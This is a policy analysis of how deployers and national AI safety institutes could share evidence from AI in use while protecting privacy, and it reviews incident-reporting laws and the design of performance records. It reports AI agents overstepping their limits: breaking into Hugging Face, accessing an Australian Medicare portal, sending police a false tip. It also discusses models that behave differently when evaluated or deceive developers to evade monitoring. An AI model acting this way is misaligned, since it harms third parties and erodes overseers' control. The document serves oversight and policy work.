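# Sharing evidence from AI in use with a national AI safety institute while protecting privacy

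## What national AI safety institutes test and what they cannot see

A national AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates AI systems, chiefly the most capable models, and informs its government about their risks. Most of its evidence comes from tests that its own staff run, often before a model's release. More evidence builds up later in the hospitals, banks and government departments that use AI in their work. These organisations are deployers, and the companies that build the models are developers. Deployment evidence means recorded facts about how a system performs in real use. It covers incidents, in which a system causes harm or breaks a limit on its behaviour; near-misses, which create a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one; and the far more common occasions when the system worked. Little of this evidence reaches the institutes. An exchange between deployers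 and an institute would have to give government this evidence without exposing patients, customers or trade secrets, and give deployers the institute's findings in a form they could rely on.

### The institutes and their powers

The British institute began building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It was still using that name in a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and access to leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

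Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute first became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). The office's current NIST web page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name fits an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, which Dinner (2026) reported on in October in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. CAISI and CAISSI are the same office, and most of its published work so far uses the older name.

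Australia has an AI Safety Institute as well, which copies the voluntary British model, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

All three depend on consent. The American centre's mandate includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators but lists no power to compel either. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, described the UK institute as technically world-class but reliant on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action. *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (MLex, 2026) summarises its call for a regulator that could compel access to models. The British position may change. Later that month the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) across 122 test runs. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since defended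 the voluntary system while declining to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. However, a legal duty of the kind under discussion would apply to testing before release and would provide no evidence from the organisations that use the models afterwards.

### What the tests measure

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is the fullest British account of method and describes the institute's first year. Staff tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks or act autonomously, how they affect individuals and society, and how strong their built-in safeguards are. They planned the work in tiers, starting with automated question sets and tasks that take a few days. A worrying result triggers one to two weeks of partly manual testing. A large jump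 in capability triggers several weeks of work by outside specialists, sometimes with controlled studies of how much the model helps people complete a task.

The AI Security Institute says that automated tests, the cheapest tier of its testing, do not mirror real-world usage and should not be the only basis for strong claims. It also tests models after release, to monitor performance "in the wild" and to set a baseline for newer models. For the baseline, its staff periodically run the same test suites on publicly available systems. This helps them compare models, but the institute still chooses the tasks and scores the answers.

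In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release and assess them afterwards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing these versions is a sensible way to find out what a malicious user could do with a model. But the results are a poor guide to the product a bank buys, which runs with its safeguards on and inside the bank's own software, instructions and checks.

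### Why testing before release is not enough

The centre itself has described the limits of such tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) says that developers and institutes mostly test under controlled conditions, which leave out the variety of real users and of the software around the model. Deployers then use the model in contexts that no tester had in mind.

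Models also give different outputs to identical inputs, so a single run of a test may miss a fault that another run would reveal. Rare faults are even easier to miss. Suppose each use has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a fault. A tester who makes 500 runs has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%, of seeing it, while a million uses would produce it about 100 times. A laboratory can make more runs, but only of situations it has thought of.

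Rao and colleagues cite work in which models recognised that they were being evaluated, and suspect that models therefore behave differently in use. They do not estimate the difference. One way to look for it would be to compare test results with records from real use, but an institute that holds only the test results cannot do this.

### What practitioners told NIST

For the same report, the centre held three workshops in April and May 2025. Two dealt with monitoring after deployment, one with participants from outside government and the other with participants from federal agencies. A larger workshop with the NIST AI Consortium followed. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Meanwhile, the team reviewed 87 papers. It started with 23 that either described monitoring in practice or advanced methods for it, and found the rest through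 citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings, which were six categories of monitoring and a list of gaps, barriers and open questions.

One gap is that the system for sharing information is immature. Participants did not know when a deployer should report a problem up the supply chain, when a developer should pass one down, or where to report odd model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Some complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over common ones. Rao and colleagues also quote the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a study of how much developers disclose, to point out that a developer knows how its model is being used only if a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from a customer,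 and passes the information on.

The other finding, which is in tension with the first, is that monitoring may itself infringe privacy. Participants asked how anyone could check a system's reliability from its logs without reading what users had typed. Removing names does not fully solve this, because the times and details of an AI agent's actions, which an incident report might contain, could help an outsider identify the user. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. The report borrows the phrase "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" for the underlying problem, which is that an institute can learn more from a more detailed record, but that record may also reveal more about a person.

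These findings are qualitative. The workshops gathered people who already cared about monitoring, and the report documents their views without measuring how often sharing fails or how often monitoring exposes anyone. The findings adequately support the claim that both problems exist and trouble practitioners in many sectors, but they are not enough to rank the problems or determine which remedy works.

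### The case for linking the evidence

Two years earlier, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, had proposed that governments take charge of the problem. Their position paper divides the evidence into three kinds:

- **Model integration and use:** which applications contain a model, and which sectors and regions use it, and how much.
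- **Application use:** what people do with an application in context, as logs, user feedback or field tests show it.
- **Incidents and impacts:** harms, near-misses and wider effects on society.

Incident reports, usage data and integration data are each weak evidence alone, so Stein and colleagues propose connecting them, which they call interconnected monitoring. In one of their examples, a job candidate complains that an AI screening tool rejected them unfairly. That complaint is an incident report about one employer. Usage data could show that a few systems do much of the screening across many companies, in which case the same bias may be occurring at all of them. Integration data could then identify the underlying model, and so where a correction would do most good. Stein and colleagues also want to link the combined evidence to specific measures that reduce the risk.

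Civil society groups have done much of the monitoring so far, with small budgets and little access to companies' data. Companies screen some usage but have few reasons to publish what they find. A government, by contrast, can mandate reports, receive voluntary ones as a neutral party and pay for the follow-up. Governments already do similar work in other fields. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the US Food and Drug Administration monitors the effects of medicines across the population and can add warnings or withdraw a product.

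Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the precedents are only partly encouraging. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, and transport accident investigation has sharply cut deaths only in high-income countries. They also list substantial obstacles. Users expect privacy. Figures on where AI sells well may help a company's competitors, and details of misuse may help attackers. Voluntary reports tend to come mostly from the companies on the best terms with government, which skews the evidence, and requiring companies to report the misuse they detect gives them a reason to detect less. The paper tests none of its proposals. It makes a good case that no other party is as well placed to combine the evidence, but its argument that doing so would reduce harm is weaker.

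The two documents are also not wholly independent, because Merlin Stein, first author on the 2024 paper, reviewed a draft of the NIST report while at the UK institute.

### Who holds what

The evidence is scattered because the work is often divided among a developer, a host that runs the model on its servers, an application builder that makes the product people use, and a deployer. For instance, Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it. Duolingo built a language-learning application on OpenAI's GPT-4. Sometimes one company fills several roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and sees more of the evidence. The table follows the supply chain in Stein and colleagues, with the deployer as a separate last link.

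| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it built the model; its own test results | How customers of other hosts and applications use the model |
| Host | Volume of use by sector and region; downtime; the data passing through its servers | The purpose and result of a use, since customers expect it not to look closely |
| Application builder | The intended task; the tools the system used; users' conversations | What happened after the user acted on an output |
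| Deployer | Whether staff corrected an output, and what followed | Changes inside the model; the experience of other deployers |

The last row matters most for an exchange. If an AI system misstates a customer's income in a loan file, the host sees an ordinary request and the application builder sees a fluent answer. Only the bank can compare the answer with the customer's payslips. But the bank cannot tell whether the error is specific to its own set-up or common to everyone who uses the model, because it cannot see other banks' files.

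Even deployers have incomplete records of AI use. Staff may use AI services through personal accounts that the employer has no record of, and suppliers may build AI into their products without showing how they handle the data. The evidence is more scattered still for models with openly available weights, which anyone can download and run. An institute can ask a cloud company that hosts such a model for usage figures, but nobody has the total when thousands of small users run it on their own machines.

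### Two flows of information

To address this, deployers and the institute would need to share information with each other. Deployers would send performance records, which are structured entries with agreed fields that summarise how a system performed over a stated period. The institute would send back its evaluation results, which deployers could compare with their own figures. If several deployers report the same kind of error, the institute has a specific problem to try to reproduce in the laboratory, and deployers can check their logs for signs of any weakness the institute finds there.

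The United States has parts of such an arrangement. In March 2026 the centre agreed to support USAi, a platform run by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June. Under the agreement, the two bodies will produce guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for agencies to measure its performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The agencies will therefore receive methods from the centre, but the announcement makes no provision for them to send their measurements back. NIST's *Announcement* describes a separate research agreement, under which the centre is working with the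 non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while the data, models or test questions stay confidential. That work could supply some of the tools for sharing measurements with the centre, but it collects no records from deployers.

Britain's October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Investigating incidents is narrower than collecting records of ordinary performance, and it starts only after something has gone wrong. In their sponsors' public descriptions, none of these arrangements includes both flows. Other countries may run such an exchange, and unpublished agreements with companies may contain reporting terms missing from the announcements.

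## What reporting rules already deliver to governments, and where they stop

Governments receive some evidence from AI in use because companies report problems under several laws and voluntary schemes. Most of the legal duties fall on developers, and most apply only after serious harm. The table compares the main reporting routes as of November 2026, including some not yet in effect.

| Route | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does an institute see it? |
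|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The system's provider; deployers must alert it and the authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Not as a matter of course |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Developer | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | The AI Office can itself evaluate models |
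| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Only if the state passes it on |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Only if the state passes it on |
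| US voluntary practices | Mainly organisations that train or test AI agents | Control incident or near-miss | Voluntary | CAISSI and the National Security Agency | Yes, if the company chooses |
| Australia (planned) | AI companies | Misbehaving models and cyber incidents | To be set | Government | Undecided |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of incident rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the largest general-purpose models. The first set covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, but Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider of what they find. A deployer that identifies a serious incident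 must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the product.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The time limits in the table run from the day the provider or deployer became aware of the incident, and the provider may send an incomplete report first.

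Article 72 comes closest to requiring evidence of ordinary performance. Providers must gather and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that deployers supply, so that they can check that the systems still comply with the Act. The provider keeps the data. A regulator can ask for the provider's documentation, but the article doesn't require anyone to send the data to an institute.

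These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Since Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, they are unlikely to produce many reports before those dates.

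Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. This is the only mandatory route by which a report goes straight to a government body that also has the power to evaluate models.

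Institutes outside the EU have a weaker claim. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. But the article allows this only with "regulatory authorities". The British institute is not a regulator, so it may not qualify.

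### California and New York

California's law, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
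- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

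The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. An institute that received these four items would know that something had gone wrong but could hardly reproduce it.

Members of the public can report too, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In principle a hospital or bank could use it, but only for events that meet the same threshold. The office must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public, according to the Counsel Stack text. The office or the state's attorney general may, but need not, pass reports to the federal government, and so to CAISI, the American institute. The office's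 first annual summary, with anonymised and combined figures, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but exempts universities engaged in academic research. The main difference is that developers must report faster, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, according to the text on the New York State Senate's website. The new office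 may share reports with other government bodies, and its annual summaries start in 2028.

Illinois has adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident in its law SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena. They also criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of companies' assessments of risks from their internal use of models. These assessments may contain the early warnings that a federal evaluator would want.

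### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, as Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

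Neither statement identifies the missing element, but the definition suggests which it might be. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out the three categories that require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena therefore examine the fourth, deception of the developer, which has to be reported only if all its elements are present. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, though this depends on how one defines deception in a machine. The breach happened during an evaluation, but arguably not one designed to provoke that behaviour. The hardest element to establish is that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited and several steps removed from mass casualties.

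They also object more generally that the definition requires conclusions before the investigation that would justify them. Someone may have to examine the evidence before it is clear whether a model deceived anyone or showed that a catastrophe had become more likely, and the purpose of a report is to obtain that evidence. I find no good answer to this in the officials' statements. A high threshold does spare the state many minor reports, but a four-item form is so easy to complete that this saves little effort.

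OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the same event, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. So whether a government was notified depended on the definition in each law.

### The American voluntary practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The National Law Review summarises their definitions, which use "SI" (super intelligence) to mean AI. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident,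 although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

These definitions are much wider than California's because they require neither injury nor damage, and they would probably cover the Hugging Face breach. They are narrower in one way, because "uninstructed" excludes actions caused by an attacker, for instance by hiding commands in text that the agent reads. The definitions would also exclude an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong figure in a document, unless it compromised a control.

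The last three practices deal with reporting. A company should first notify anyone whose systems its agents compromised, even if they weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. It should then make any reports the law requires. After that, it can voluntarily send information on AI incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the National Security Agency. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Voluntary reporting is the only American route in the table that names an institute as a recipient, and companies can choose not to use it. The final practice is to share information publicly where appropriate.

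In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says this demand covers more kinds of events than the voluntary practices do, including hacks and attempts by users to defeat a model's safeguards, but he cites no statute that would enforce it.

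The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, objects that this leaves out most of the people affected. The executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He also argues that a developer can see what its agent attempted, but only the organisation whose system it entered can see what the attempt did. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point is sound, and it suggests that a developer's report is incomplete without a record from the affected organisation.

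### Australia and the Medicare portal

One of those cases shows how long a report can take to arrive. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of the access | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the Australian government | 84 |

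TechRadar also gives the interval as 84 days. OpenAI's internal investigation found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24, which cites Reuters. Prime minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the last part of this delay. OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified the government 10 to 40 days later, depending on the exact date. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the 44 to 74 days before that, because it runs from when the developer knows or has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. It is also unclear whether the access, which hurt nobody, would have met the American states' definition of an incident. In a similar case, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia in July. The company took 72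 days to detect it and notified the police in early October. Deadlines do not help with events that a developer has not noticed, and in both cases the affected organisation might have noticed sooner if it had known what to look for.

Delay can also destroy evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep their system logs for 90 days. On that schedule, the Australian government would have had six days after the notification to save the earliest entries.

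In November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a review that followed the incident. ČT24 reports that Australia will require technology companies to report cyber incidents and AI systems that depart from their intended operation. A new regulator will check safety measures, carry out independent evaluations of models and impose large penalties, and a bill is due in parliament in 2027. *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, from the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, cites The Guardian and reports that there were 18 recommendations and that the government has agreed to *consider* mandatory reporting, along with duties to manage serious risks, permit independent evaluation and publish safety frameworks. Until the bill appears, the UA.News account seems safer to rely on.

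Neither account explains what Australia's existing AI Safety Institute would do. Its natural role is technical adviser to the regulator, which could give it access to mandatory reports while leaving enforcement to the regulator. None of the American laws provides for this arrangement.

### Near-misses and independent investigation

GovAI argues that incident rules in US states and the EU neither reliably bring incidents to light nor ensure that anyone learns from them. The public heard of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations would require developers to also report near-misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.

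One argument for reporting near-misses is that serious incidents are rare, so a government that waits for them learns slowly. Near-misses are presumably more common, and they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Hoefer adds that a collection of near-misses can show which failures recur, which safeguards stop them and which alarming events seldom lead to harm.

Near-misses are hard to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, defining an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done, but notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Suppose that an agent tries to reach a forbidden system and a filter stops it. The event is an incident under the paper's definition if it could have caused harm, probably a near-miss under the federal practices, and very likely neither under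 SB 53. A government that added up reports from the three schemes would be counting different things. A mandatory rule also has to tell a company which of its many blocked actions to report. A company with strong filters will block more actions than one with weak filters, so the total is weak evidence of which company is safer.

GovAI's third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The EU rules do not require them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI voluntarily admitted researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report gave the public far more detail than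 a four-item form would have, but it could not establish whether the company should have acted sooner.

An institute has the technical staff for such an investigation, and often has access to the models. But it would be investigating companies whose goodwill it needs for its other tests, so a law would have to give it, or a separate body, the right to demand evidence. GovAI's other recommendations that would support this work include rules on what data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and follow-up to confirm that a developer has fixed the fault and that others have learned from it. GovAI also wants to pilot legal protection for early, candid reports. However, none of the seven recommendations listed in its summary would require deployers to report.

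### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

The case for mandatory reporting is strongest where a company would rather keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny, while less cooperative companies escape it. Requiring every company in scope to report removes this disadvantage. It also lets government infer from a lack of reports that a company had no reportable incidents, provided that companies detect their incidents and obey the law. OpenAI and Anthropic accept at least part of the argument. According to ČT24, both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents caused by their agents, and conceded that disclosure is currently at their own discretion.

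The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it can cover more than a law can. A law with penalties needs a threshold that a court can apply, and legislators tend to set it high. A voluntary scheme can accept reports of half-understood events, near-misses and entirely new kinds of failure, including from organisations that no law covers, and the agency that runs it can change the questions without new legislation. The record so far gives this argument some support. Developers' own disclosures produced those roughly 30 accounts in about four months, while California has yet to publish its first summary. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. But the disclosures came during intense public attention, and companies may be less forthcoming once it passes.

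Voluntary schemes can also bypass government. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reported that it was unclear how these developers implement and use the agreement. NIST's slides from a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Most of the laws above set up only incident reporting.

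Mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together, and in 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining them with reports from citizens. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a simple notice when something serious happens and a full report once it has dealt with the problem. It could submit less urgent material periodically, in anonymised and combined form. I think using both systems is better than choosing one. Companies have most reason to conceal serious events, so reporting these needs to be mandatory, with a low threshold and a short form. Near-misses are harder to define, and a voluntary scheme could test definitions before legislators adopt one. Both systems depend on candour, which fear of liability may discourage.

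### Reports from the public

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who uses a particular AI system or is affected by it should be able to report a problem, and that an administrator should combine the reports to evaluate the system. The administrator may be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government agency or charity. The administrator decides in advance what pattern in the reports would lead it to act. Dai and colleagues know of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

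Their model is VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Officials look for a problem that appears with one vaccine more often than the normal rate would predict, and then investigate. A single report of heart inflammation proves little, since people develop it for many reasons, but analysis of VAERS reports helped to establish that the raised risk after Covid-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. They attribute this to the bureau's emphasis on resolving complaints one by one. California's public portal may face the same problem, since it invites reports on any frontier model and the state has to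 combine them only once a year.

For AI, the nearest working example comes from a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on a product that drafts notes of medical appointments. The reports contained the product's text, the clinicians' edits and free-text remarks. Researchers grouped similar comments and found types of error that could affect patients' safety. One pattern might be that the product tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital can pass such a finding to the developer and warn its staff. But because the hospital collected the reports itself, an institute would still depend on it to learn the result.

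An outside administrator avoids this dependence but has less to work with. The expected number of reports from a group of people is

reports = N × h × r

where N is the number of people exposed to the system, h is the share who experience a problem, and r is the share of those who report it. The administrator sees only the product. Suppose that a bank's AI system assesses 2,000 applicants from one group and 8,000 from another, and that the groups send in 70 and 130 reports of unfair treatment. The first group reports at 3.5% and the second at about 1.6%, a ratio of roughly 2.2. If the first group is also twice as likely to report a problem, the difference in actual harm shrinks to about 8%, which could easily be chance.

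One method that Dai and colleagues discuss deals with this by assuming a limit on how far reporting rates can differ, then testing whether the excess is too large for that limit to explain. The test is sequential, so the administrator can check after every new report. Repeating an ordinary statistical test that often would eventually produce a false alarm by chance, so a sequential test sets its threshold to keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%. But the method still needs the make-up of the group exposed to the system, which the bank knows but the administrator may not.

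Other weaknesses are harder to correct. People can organise to flood the system with false reports, and many who have a problem will never report it. Someone who does not know that an AI system assessed their application cannot report on it. Foundations pay for many outside audits of this kind, and Dai and colleagues warn that many of the auditors eventually shut down. A government could pay for such a system indefinitely, and an institute could run it. The reports would be most useful for discovering types of failure that no tester had thought of, but they cannot show how common those failures are.

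### Ordinary performance and the missing deployers

Every route in the table starts with something going wrong, so none requires the company to send the government an exposure count, the number of uses in which an error could have occurred. Suppose two systems each produce 12 serious errors in a year. If deployers used the first 10,000 times and the second 2 million times, their error rates are 1,200 per million and 6 per million, but the incident reports would look the same. A system with no reports is even harder to interpret, because it may work well, its users may have failed to notice the errors, or it may have no users.

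These reporting routes also leave out most deployers. The American state laws apply to developers of the very largest models, and the federal practices mention deployers as a possible secondary audience. The EU does place duties on deployers, but these cover only high-risk systems and, under the new timetable, will not begin until the end of 2027. Even then, the authorities would have no record of much that happens in use. For example, when a bank employee corrects an income that the system misstated in a loan file, nobody has suffered serious harm and no agent has bypassed a control. The bank might tell the provider, but none of these routes would require it to tell the government how often this happens or how many files the system got right.

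## Designing a record of how an AI system performs in use

Unlike incident reports, a performance record includes the number of uses and the results of checking some of them. Its fields need to be chosen carefully, because a long form is a burden to complete and a short one may omit details needed to interpret the numbers.

### Starting from the institute's question

In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on computer logs, under which every decision about what to record should trace back to a specific question that someone will need to answer. The same rule suits performance records. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), a complete log can still be useless if it arrives late, lacks an important detail or has been reduced to a summary that can't support an investigation. A performance record is a summary from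 the start, so the institute has to decide which question it needs answered before anyone collects the figures.

The design of a record also depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists the policy goal first among seven aspects of a reporting system's design, and Stein and colleagues describe the usual goals as learning and accountability. The record in this section is for learning. Assigning blame for an error would require much more detail about individual cases.

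In an invented example, forty hospitals use the same AI model to draft discharge summaries, which describe a patient's stay and the care that should follow. A clinician checks, edits and signs each draft. The institute wants to know how often the drafts contain errors that could affect a patient's care, and whether the rate changes when the developer updates the model.

That question determines most of the fields in the record. To find out how often errors occur, the institute needs the number of errors and the number of drafts that someone examined. To know which errors could affect care, it needs a severity scale and a reviewer qualified to apply it. To compare updates, it needs the model's version and the dates of use. It does not need patients' names, the text of every draft or the time that each request took. If it also wanted to know whether the drafts were worse for patients who speak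 little English, it would have to ask in advance for separate counts for those patients, because it could not recover them from the totals.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories, which overlap somewhat. The table applies them to the invented hospitals.

| Category | What it measures | Invented hospital example | Value for national comparison |
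|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Errors in drafts | High, among deployers with the same task |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Outages | Limited, since hosts have better figures |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Clinicians' corrections | High for corrections, low for satisfaction surveys |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in a referral letter | Best as individual case reports |
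| Compliance | Adherence to laws and rules | Whether a clinician signed every summary | Low, since rules differ by sector |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | A rise in readmissions | Needs data from beyond the deployers |

A national record should draw mainly on functionality and human factors, though even these figures are comparable only within one task. Participants in the NIST workshops said that different uses of AI need different measures, and one complained that this prevented their organisation from building common monitoring tools. A 3% error rate has different consequences in discharge summaries than in loan files, so ranking the two systems by error rate would be pointless. Satisfaction surveys are a poor basis for comparison even within one task. One participant expected users to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy.

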